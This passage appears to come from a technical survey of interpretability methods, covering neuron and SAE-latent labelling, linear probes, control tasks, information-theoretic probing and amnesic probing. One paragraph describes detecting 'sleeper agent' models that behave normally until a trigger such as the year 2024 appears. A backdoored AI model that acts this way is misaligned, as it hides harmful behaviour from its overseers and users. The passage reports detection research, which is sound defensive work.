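Labelling tools usually mark the token with the highest activation, which draws attention to that word, but the cause of the activation may be elsewhere. Kim and colleagues have one category for labels that omit a shared context, such as a topic, domain or tone, and another for labels that omit a surface pattern, such as a common word ending.

A label has probably missed some context if the peak tokens are commas or words like "the", or if the unit doesn't activate on the same word in other texts. Suppose a unit activates most strongly on "it" in "Whisk the eggs, add the flour and leave it". Someone might label the unit "the pronoun 'it'". But if it doesn't activate on "it" in "Call the plumber, pay the bill and leave it", the label should mention cooking.

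The cause of an activation may also lie outside the excerpt shown. To find it, a researcher can restore the full text and shorten it from the left. If the activation is 7.8 with 200 preceding tokens, 7.6 with 64 and 0.4 with 32, something between 32 and 64 tokens back probably matters. A useful second test is to replace that passage with neutral text of the same length, because cutting text also changes the position of every remaining token.

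### The label leaves out the effect on the output

Labels from top examples describe what activates a unit, which may differ from how the unit affects the output. For example, one unit activates on text about business competition but promotes text about war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two kinds of description based on a unit's effect on the output.

The first, VocabProj, needs no input text. It multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An explainer model receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label. The second, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random prompts, amplifies the unit and averages the change in each token's score. The explainer then receives the tokens whose scores changed most.

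Gur-Arieh and colleagues put these labels through their input and output tests. For SAE latents in the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, these percentages of labels passed:

| Evidence behind the label | Input test | Output test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-activating examples | 56.4 | 49.6 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 |
| All three, with one label written from the combined evidence | 62.7 | 51.6 |
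| All three, with the separate labels joined together | 39.1 | 55.5 |

The margins of error are about three points, so the single methods hardly differ on the output test here. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, all three passed it 43 to 44% of the time. On the Gemma 2 latents, VocabProj beat top examples more clearly, by about seven points. The case for combining the evidence is stronger than that for replacing the examples.

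Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared labels from top examples with output-based labels from VocabProj for 100 latents. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the VocabProj label was a more general version of the one from top examples. In another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation.

Output-based labels take little computation to produce. For the MLP units of Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj needed about 1/140 of the computation required to collect top examples from 25,000 short texts. VocabProj works less well in early layers, and neither method works well for a unit whose role is hard to express in words, such as one that tracks a token's position.

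### The true trigger is rare or absent

Sorting a corpus by activation always produces a top ten, even if the corpus contains nothing that the unit strongly responds to. The unit may then receive a plausible label based on weak activations. If a unit's activation peaks at 3 on one corpus and at 12 on another, the first corpus probably lacks the unit's main trigger. In BERT, the activation ranges of the top-ten examples from two corpora overlapped only 38% of the time.

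A second corpus can also support a label. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a collection of answers based on supplied documents to label a latent in Llama 3.1 8B as firing when the model is about to produce specific numbers or dates that are probably false. The latent's strongest activations in 10,000 samples of a chat corpus, which included clinical dialogues and German text, also fitted the label.

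When a latent never fires on a corpus, its effect on the model's output may suggest which inputs to try. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents in Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as "dead" because no text in its corpus activated them. For each latent, they used its effect on the output to create 1,600 prompts. A language model wrote some of these as sentences, but most were random combinations of tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses. In the residual stream, 62% of the latents fired on at least one of their prompts, compared with 9% in the MLP layers.

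One activation in 1,600 attempts is a low threshold for success. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was a start marker and a single token, which is weak evidence for a label. These results do show that many of these latents were inactive because of the corpus.

### A checklist for labels from top examples

1. **Use several corpora.** Choose corpora of different kinds, such as web pages, fiction and chat, and write a label from each before comparing them. Compare the peak activations as well. If the labels disagree, look for a broader description that fits all the examples, or state which corpus each label applies to.

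2. **Cover all activation levels.** *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the non-zero activations. It tests the labels on separate articles, using active texts from every quarter and random silent ones. A harder test uses silent texts on which a similar latent fires.

3. **Run a random-direction control.** Take random directions from the same layer, with a threshold that makes them fire about as often as the unit. Put them through the same corpus, labeller and test, and don't tell the labeller which is which. If their labels score as well as the unit's, the unit's label may still be accurate, but its score is no evidence that the unit is special. For a claim about what the network has learned, repeat the procedure on a copy with random weights.

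## Training a probe for a predefined label

People who label units often know in advance what they are looking for. For example, a company may want to detect when users ask its model for help with a crime, and have little interest in what else the model's units respond to. It can collect examples of such requests and train a probe to recognise them from the model's activations.

### From a concept to a trained probe

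Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations carry the information that a named person is a politician. The researcher first defines "politician", deciding whether borderline cases such as monarchs and failed candidates count, and then collects examples that fit the definition (positives) and examples that don't (negatives).

The negative examples largely determine what the probe detects. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a probe for politicians. If the negatives are random words, a probe that merely detects people will do well, because few random words are names. If the negatives are all names of non-politicians, the probe may detect political content in general, including the phrase "The Democratic Party". It is safer to include both athletes' names and party names among the negatives, and to match the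 positives and negatives on everything else, such as nationality, period and length.

Poor matching is easy to miss. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the image network ResNet-50, each using 50 images with the object and 50 without. They ran each probe on more images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted. For horses, these might be pictures of empty fields. They then trained a second probe to detect these mistakes, using no images of the object. It still distinguished images with the object from images without it 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the original probe and 50% for guessing. Much of the original probes' accuracy therefore probably came from things that often appear with the object.

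Next, the researcher chooses a token position and a layer. The last token of a name is a natural choice, because a model that reads from left to right hasn't seen the whole name before then. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, Gurnee and colleagues average the activations over all tokens. This average doesn't show whether a neuron fires on all French words or only on French nouns. Researchers can choose the layer by training a probe at each one and keeping the probe that does best on validation data, which are labelled examples set aside for such choices. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) found that probes for colours were accurate at every layer of image networks, while probes for objects were more accurate at deeper layers.

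The researcher then runs the model on every example and stores the activation vector h. The probe turns h into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If h = (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), w = (1.2, −0.8, 0.3) and b = −1.0, then w·h + b = 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 1.0 = 1.3, and p ≈ 0.79. Training adjusts w and b to minimise

−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

over the n examples, where y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. The example above adds about 0.24 to the sum if the person is a politician and about 1.54 if not.

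The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. It matters because h may have thousands of entries when there are only a hundred training examples. Some choice of w will then separate those examples perfectly, as happened for all 148 of the object concepts above. Without this penalty, training could keep lowering the loss indefinitely by making the weights larger.

A probe's accuracy on its training examples doesn't show how good it is. It has to be tested on new examples, preferably from a different source, because examples from one source may share a quirk. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such a quirk in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a probe could do well on test texts from the same dataset just by detecting the final character.

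Simple baselines also help to catch such problems. A classifier that sees only the raw words, or here only the last character, shows how much of the task can be done without a language model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists other comparisons, including always guessing the most common answer and training the same probe on a network with random weights. An accuracy of 88% may be impressive or poor, depending on how accurate these baselines are. Selectivity, which uses randomly assigned labels, tests whether the probe has just memorised its examples.

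### The label belongs to a direction

The label "politician" applies to the direction w, and the network may have no neuron or SAE latent that matches it. It is therefore risky to give the same label to the neurons with the largest weights.

A probe can give a neuron a large weight even if the neuron has nothing to do with the label. Suppose neuron A's activation is the sum of two parts, one that is 1 for politicians and 0 for everyone else, and one that varies with the length of the text. Neuron B's activation is the length part alone. A probe with weights of 1 on A and −1 on B subtracts the length part and detects politicians perfectly. The two weights are equal in size, although B has nothing to do with politicians.

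An alternative to training is to use the difference between the average activations of the positives and the negatives as the probe's weights. If the two groups' texts are equally long on average, the weights are 1 and 0, so neuron B has no effect. This probe is a worse detector here, but its weights are easier to interpret. Trained weights also depend on how the probe is trained. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that different optimisation algorithms, applied without regularisation, led to significantly different weights.

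### Finding single neurons that match the concept

Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes, which use at most k neurons, to identify specific neurons rather than a direction. Trying every combination is slow, since a layer of 3,072 neurons has nearly five billion sets of three, so they first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. For small k, they then found the best set of these neurons exactly. For larger k, they trained a probe repeatedly, each time dropping the neurons with the smallest weights.

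They did this for more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models. With k = 1, they found a neuron that is active on French text and another that fires on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Detecting the phrase "social security" took more than one neuron. Three neurons in one layer each fire on it and on many unrelated phrases, but the unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations picks out "social security" almost perfectly. Superposition in a real model would produce this pattern.

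However, a concept that needs several neurons isn't always in superposition. "Athlete" may need several because the model has a neuron for each sport. A researcher can check this by testing whether only one of them fires for any given athlete.

The errors of a one-neuron probe are informative too. A neuron that fires on nearly all positives and also on many negatives may respond to something broader than the concept, or to several unrelated things. One that fires on few negatives but misses many positives probably responds to something narrower. For example, a probe for verbs led to a neuron that fires on most verbs but not on passive ones. (Papers on probes use "precision" for the share of firings that fit the concept, which is label recall in the terms used here, and "recall" for what is here label precision.)

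These measures depend on which negative examples are chosen. One neuron scored almost perfectly as a detector of scientific paper titles, but paper titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negatives to affect the score.

A probe's score is also more informative when k, the number of neurons it uses, is small. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from small subsets of the 768 neurons in a layer of BERT. With 30 neurons, average accuracy was 81% when they were chosen at random and 95% with the best selection method. With 100 neurons, the figures were 92% and 98%. A good score from 100 neurons is therefore weak evidence that a method has selected the right ones.

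### Ranking units by AUC

A researcher can also score each unit separately by using its activation as the detector, without training anything. A common score is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives have activations of 5 and 3 and three negatives have 4, 1 and 0, the positive is higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't require a cut-off, and researchers also use it to score probes.

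The same calculation can find a label for a unit. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) searched a set of labels, and combinations of them using "and", "or" and "not", for the one with the highest AUC. For one neuron in the image network ResNet-18, the best label was "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", which had an AUC of 0.96 but covered only 0.3% of the images. A search restricted to broader labels returned public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, which covered 1.6% of the images but had an AUC of 0.82. Labels with the highest AUC tend to be narrow, so it helps to also report how many inputs a label covers.

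### Network Dissection: matching channels to labelled regions

AUC ignores where in an image a channel is active. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses that location. The paper introduced Broden, a collection of images labelled for about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

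For each channel, they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. They enlarged the channel's grid of activations to the size of the image and marked the pixels above the threshold. If M is the set of marked pixels in an image and L is the set of pixels with a given label, the score is intersection over union:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

where the sums run over the images. The channel receives the label with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

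In this invented case, a channel has 1,000 marked pixels across all images:

| Label | Pixels with the label | Overlap with the channel | Union | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamp | 3,000 | 600 | 3,400 | 0.18 |
| Table | 20,000 | 700 | 20,300 | 0.03 |

The channel overlaps slightly more with tables than with lamps, perhaps because lamps stand on tables, but it is labelled "lamp" because tables cover so many pixels where the channel is inactive. An IoU of 0.04 is not trivial to reach, because the activation threshold lets a channel mark only about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels, even a channel that marks only pixels inside the concept has an IoU of about 0.05. The score is therefore biased against large concepts such as sky.

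Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers whether Network Dissection's labels described the image regions that activated each channel most. They included only channels for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer of the image network AlexNet, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of those written by people. The automatic labels did worse there largely because Network Dissection can only use labels from the Broden collection, which has few words for the simple patterns found in that layer.

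Network Dissection also tested whether individual channels match concepts better than random directions do. It randomly rotated the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each channel with a mixture of all of them and loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Random directions did much better in BERT, perhaps because AlexNet, unlike BERT's residual stream, applies a non-linear function to each unit separately. Network Dissection is also a stricter test than looking for a theme in ten sentences, which may explain some of the difference.

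Bykov and colleagues compared AUC and Network Dissection on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each stands for one class. For ResNet-18, AUC found the right class for 73.2% of the neurons and Network Dissection for 19.2%. This comparison disadvantages Network Dissection, because an output neuron gives one value per image and no map of where the object is. For two networks that produce maps, both methods were right at least 95% of the time.

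### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues used a probe to study how a concept affects a network's output. To study stripes, they would collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from a layer's activations, and take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. This direction, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector, v. In some cases, 30 pictures of a concept were enough to train the classifier.

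They then asked whether a small step along v would raise the network's score for a class such as "zebra". For one picture, the answer is the sign of

S = ∇score · v

where the gradient ∇score lists how fast the zebra score changes with each activation in the layer. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then S = 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so adding "stripes" raises the score. The share of zebra pictures with a positive S is the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"). If S is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8.

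Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. The vector is therefore trained many times, typically 500, with different random pictures as negatives, and the concept is kept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This check removed a result in which dots had seemed important for recognising zebras.

One test of TCAV with a known answer used networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written on it that was sometimes wrong. Removing the captions and checking whether accuracy fell showed which networks relied on them. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely followed these results. TCAV also helped to explain an error in a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and its output for "mild" was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade.

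Any fault in the probe also affects the TCAV score. If the "stripes" vector partly represents grassland, a high score for zebras may be partly due to grass. The score also reflects only the effect of very small steps along v, so it is weaker evidence than removing the concept from the activations and observing the output.

### Do SAE latents make better probes?

If each SAE latent had one meaning, a few should be enough to detect most concepts, and a probe built from them might need fewer examples and make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence implies another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

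For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positives and negatives, and trained a logistic probe on those. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression. They then imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one with the best AUC on validation data and uses it on new data, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options would improve the final result.

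SAE probes did not improve performance. With plenty of balanced data, a practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or training labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, they often did worse than logistic regression. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", the best SAE latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it does not fire on the French phrase.

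Their study also shows that a weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation over the whole text but the baselines read only the last token, that share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines included a probe that learns which tokens to focus on.

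Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, also found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data, and partly for this reason they gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the study's tests for that concept. Newer ways of training latents haven't obviously helped. On the same 113 tasks, the method in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) was no better than an ordinary SAE at concentrating a concept in one, two or five latents, and the method in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) performed close to the best SAEs.

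SAE latents are still useful for labelling, because a probe needs labelled examples of each concept and so cannot reveal one that nobody thought of. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are most valuable for finding such concepts, and Barez and colleagues likewise recommend supervised methods for known concepts and SAEs for exploration.

The two can also check each other. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label, "names of researchers and scientific authors", gave no hint of this. In the dataset of human and AI texts, a latent that fired on full stops led them to the quirk in the endings. They later found that they could have discovered the quirk without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over a large corpus and looking at its top-activating tokens.

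### Where probes do well

A probe is trained to detect a predefined label, so anyone with labelled data can measure how often it is wrong. Its error rates also let a user estimate how many of its warnings will be right in practice. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 messages are requests for help with a crime, and a probe catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag about 9 real requests and 100 harmless messages, so only about 8% of its warnings will be right. That may be fine if a slower, more careful check follows, but not if the system blocks users automatically. The error rates of a label written from top-activating examples are unknown until someone tests it.

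Running a probe also takes very little computation, because the model computes h anyway. In Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe uses 2,304 multiplications per token, roughly a millionth of what the model uses.

Probes sometimes need very little data. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which MacDiarmid and others tested a detector on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024. The detector was the difference between average activations on contrasting prompts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?". Neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in these prompts, but the detector recognised triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers suggested that the trigger changes the activations so much that many directions would have worked. The detector was useful for flagging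 triggered inputs, but "danger" may be the wrong label for its direction.

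## What a probe's accuracy shows and does not show

Other accurate probes, like the sleeper-agent detector, have doubtful labels. High accuracy on new examples shows that a probe can predict the label from the activations, but the network may still not represent the concept. The probe may have learned the task from its own training data, detected something that usually accompanies the concept, or read information that the network never uses. Researchers have developed separate checks for these problems.

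### The probe may learn the task itself

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognise parts of speech, using nearly a million labelled words. The probe could memorise the part of speech of each word, for example that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It would then need the activations only to identify each word, so its accuracy would not be evidence of how the network handles grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this. A control task is a task that a probe can solve only by memorising. For parts of speech, they built one as follows:

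1. They listed every distinct word in the corpus.
2. For each word, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely to come up.
3. They gave every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context. If "dog" drew "preposition", it counted as a preposition in every sentence.
4. They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, and measured its accuracy on new sentences.

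Because the tags are random, learning one word's tag doesn't help the probe predict another's, so it has to recognise each word and store its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this one.

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which have a hidden layer of ReLU units between the activations and the output.

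| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn random tags for most words. It may also have memorised the real tags, so its lead of 0.1 points over the linear probe is no evidence of extra grammatical information in ELMo. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not raise the selectivity of the multilayer probes on this task, but using fewer hidden units or fewer training sentences did.

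The probes also made different mistakes. The multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe was more often right. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe learned its own distinction by combining separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun".

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were almost as accurate on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but their selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the second layer. Probes on the second layer were less able to rely on the identity of each word, so training probably contributed more to their accuracy than the 0.3-point difference suggests.

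High selectivity is evidence that a probe's accuracy does not come mainly from memorising words. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) used it this way for the language model RoBERTa in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*. Their probe scored 96% on parts of speech and 63% on the control task, and they accepted its selectivity of 33 as in line with earlier probes. Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to build a control task for a property of a whole sentence. Few sentences occur twice, so a probe cannot memorise them as it memorises words.

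### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to choosing a weaker probe on purpose. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much the activations R reduce uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before the activations are known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss, which training minimises, cannot be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting any probe's expected loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the label, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the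 activations encoding it.

Whether a model's activations contain information about a sentence's grammar is, mathematically, an almost trivial question. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar, and if the model gives every word in every sentence a different vector, none is lost either. The activations then contain exactly as much of this information as the original text.

Pimentel and colleagues asked how much information the activations add beyond the word itself. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. A probe on a multilingual version of BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fixed word vectors, which ignore context, reduced it to 0.39. BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or about 4% of the total. It had an advantage in only five of the 11 languages tested. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, it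 had an advantage in all 11, but of no more than about 12%. Part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what a model extracts from context, because the word itself usually gives the answer.

They also criticised control tasks. A table listing a tag for each word solves a control task almost perfectly, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. This dispute may matter little in practice, because Belinkov reports that *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found control tasks and the word-only comparison almost equivalent in theory and experiments.

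Pimentel and colleagues accept that activations can make information easier to extract, and call for a rigorous definition of ease. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9, 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1.

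Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the cost has to reflect how hard the probe is to learn. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without using a probe. Both then train identical probes on these labels, and Alice uses hers to send the labels up to the 0.2% mark. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the amount each time. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the description length is

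L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations)

where the sum covers all later labels and each p comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks. If the probe needs many examples before it predicts well, L is large even if its final accuracy is excellent.

Voita and Titov compared accuracy with description length on ELMo's word embeddings, using a probe with two hidden layers. Its accuracy was 93.7% for real parts of speech and 96.3% for random tags, a selectivity of −2.6. The description lengths were 173 and 302 kilobits, so the real tags were much easier to learn. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was never shorter for them. Description length also distinguished trained networks from random ones more clearly. In another experiment, replacing ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones lowered accuracy only from 97.8%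 to 95.7%, but raised the description length from 192 to 294 kilobits.

A short description length is evidence that a label is easy to learn from the activations. For someone labelling a direction, this is more useful than knowing that the activations contain the information somewhere.

### A probe that only seemed unselective

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan found this in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where they probed GPT-2 without a separate classifier. They placed 200 trainable vectors before the text, kept GPT-2's weights fixed and read the label from its next-token prediction. They then repeated the test on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

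| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity | Part of speech, random GPT-2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| Multilayer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

The prompting probe relies heavily on the trained network, even though it has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. On the random network, it did barely better than always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.6%. Its accuracy on the control task fell to 7.7% on that network, so it had needed the trained network even to learn random tags. One likely reason is that a trained network makes the identity of each word easy for the probe to use.

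Low selectivity is a reason to run the probe on a network with random weights too, but it doesn't show that the probe is too powerful. If accuracy falls sharply on the random network, the probe depends on something the original network gained in training, although this could still be word identity rather than grammar.

### The probe may track something that accompanies the label

A probe meant to detect horses may instead detect the fields they often stand in. Such a probe isn't memorising anything, so it can pass all the checks described so far. Matching the positive and negative examples helps, but some differences usually remain. A nuisance control uses a classifier that receives only superficial features of the inputs to measure how far those differences could explain the result.

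*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) develops such a control for probes that test whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The probe learns to separate the suspect questions from reference questions that the model is unlikely to have seen. However, the two sets may also differ in date, topic or style. Braun cites Das and colleagues, who separated the two sets in several widely used datasets without using the model at all.

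Braun's nuisance classifier receives four kinds of features:

- the average of the token embeddings, before any layer has combined them
- the frequencies of short character sequences
- simple statistics such as length, word length and the share of digits and punctuation
- the probability of the text according to a different language model, which should not have trained on the questions.

Excess separability is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of this classifier. If the probe scores 68% and the classifier 64%, the excess is 4 percentage points, which does not necessarily mean that the probe has found something beyond surface differences.

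Braun showed in simulations that this conclusion can be badly wrong. In data with no trace of training on the questions, a test based on the excess should have raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. It did so 3% of the time when the classifier had 96 surface features, the same number as the probe, but 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The extra features, which might seem like a precaution, made the test worse because the larger classifier learned less well from only a few hundred examples. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, which made the probe look better by comparison.

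Braun addresses this by looking at how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. The nuisance classifier's accuracy is the same at every layer, so it cancels out. Surface differences can also become easier or harder to detect with depth, so Braun estimates a baseline by splitting the reference questions into two groups that differ on the surface about as much as the original sets. Braun then tests whether the probe's accuracy changes with depth in a way that this baseline doesn't explain, judging significance by shuffling the labels and refitting the probe many times.

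One test on real models gave a p-value of 0.0075, which would normally count as strong evidence. But the baseline varied a lot with how the reference questions were split, and allowing for this raised the p-value to 0.0745. Braun found no reliable evidence of contamination in any of the models.

The same kind of control can be used for other probes, preferably with a nuisance classifier that has about as many features as the probe. If the probe is clearly more accurate than that classifier, it probably uses more than the listed features, but it may still depend on a difference that nobody listed.

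### The network may not use what the probe reads

Networks can contain information they don't need. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

To test whether a network uses some information, a researcher can remove it and see whether the network gets worse at its own task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this as follows:

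1. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from the activations.
2. They removed the directions that the probe used. For a direction ŵ of length 1, this means replacing h with h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ. If h = (2, 1) and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), then h·ŵ = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has an activation of zero along ŵ.
3. They trained a new probe on what was left and removed its directions too, repeating this until the probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
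4. They passed the remaining activations to the rest of the model and measured its performance.
5. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, where each token has 768 activations. BERT's task was to predict each word in a sentence. The words were visible in the input, so it was right 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
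| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to the importance of the information detected. Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, against a baseline of about 59% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing this information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. With the words hidden, it reduced accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker, because the procedure removed almost the whole layer and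 random removal was nearly as destructive.

The result for phrase boundaries applies only to this layer and this task. When the words were hidden, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. This information mattered most in the middle layers, so BERT may use phrase boundaries early on and no longer use them at the end.

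Removing information about a property can also remove other information correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Performance recovered for most properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so in that case the removal had taken out more than intended.

### Deleting one direction is not enough

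Deleting only the direction that the probe found usually leaves the information in the network, according to *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026). Researchers commonly use this deletion as a shortcut for testing whether the network needs the information. They conclude that it does if performance gets much worse, and that it doesn't otherwise, but Jiang found that neither conclusion follows.

Deleting the direction a probe reads can leave the same information elsewhere in the layer. Suppose a layer has two activations that both equal y, the answer to a yes-or-no question, so h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe stops working, but a new one can read y from the second activation. The network fails if its later layers read the first activation, but works as before if they read the second.

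Jiang trained 60 small networks, four for each combination of five network types and three tasks. The tasks were tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far (parity), following a series of rearrangements of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. In each network, Jiang deleted the probe's direction and trained a new probe on the remaining activations. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of the 60 networks.

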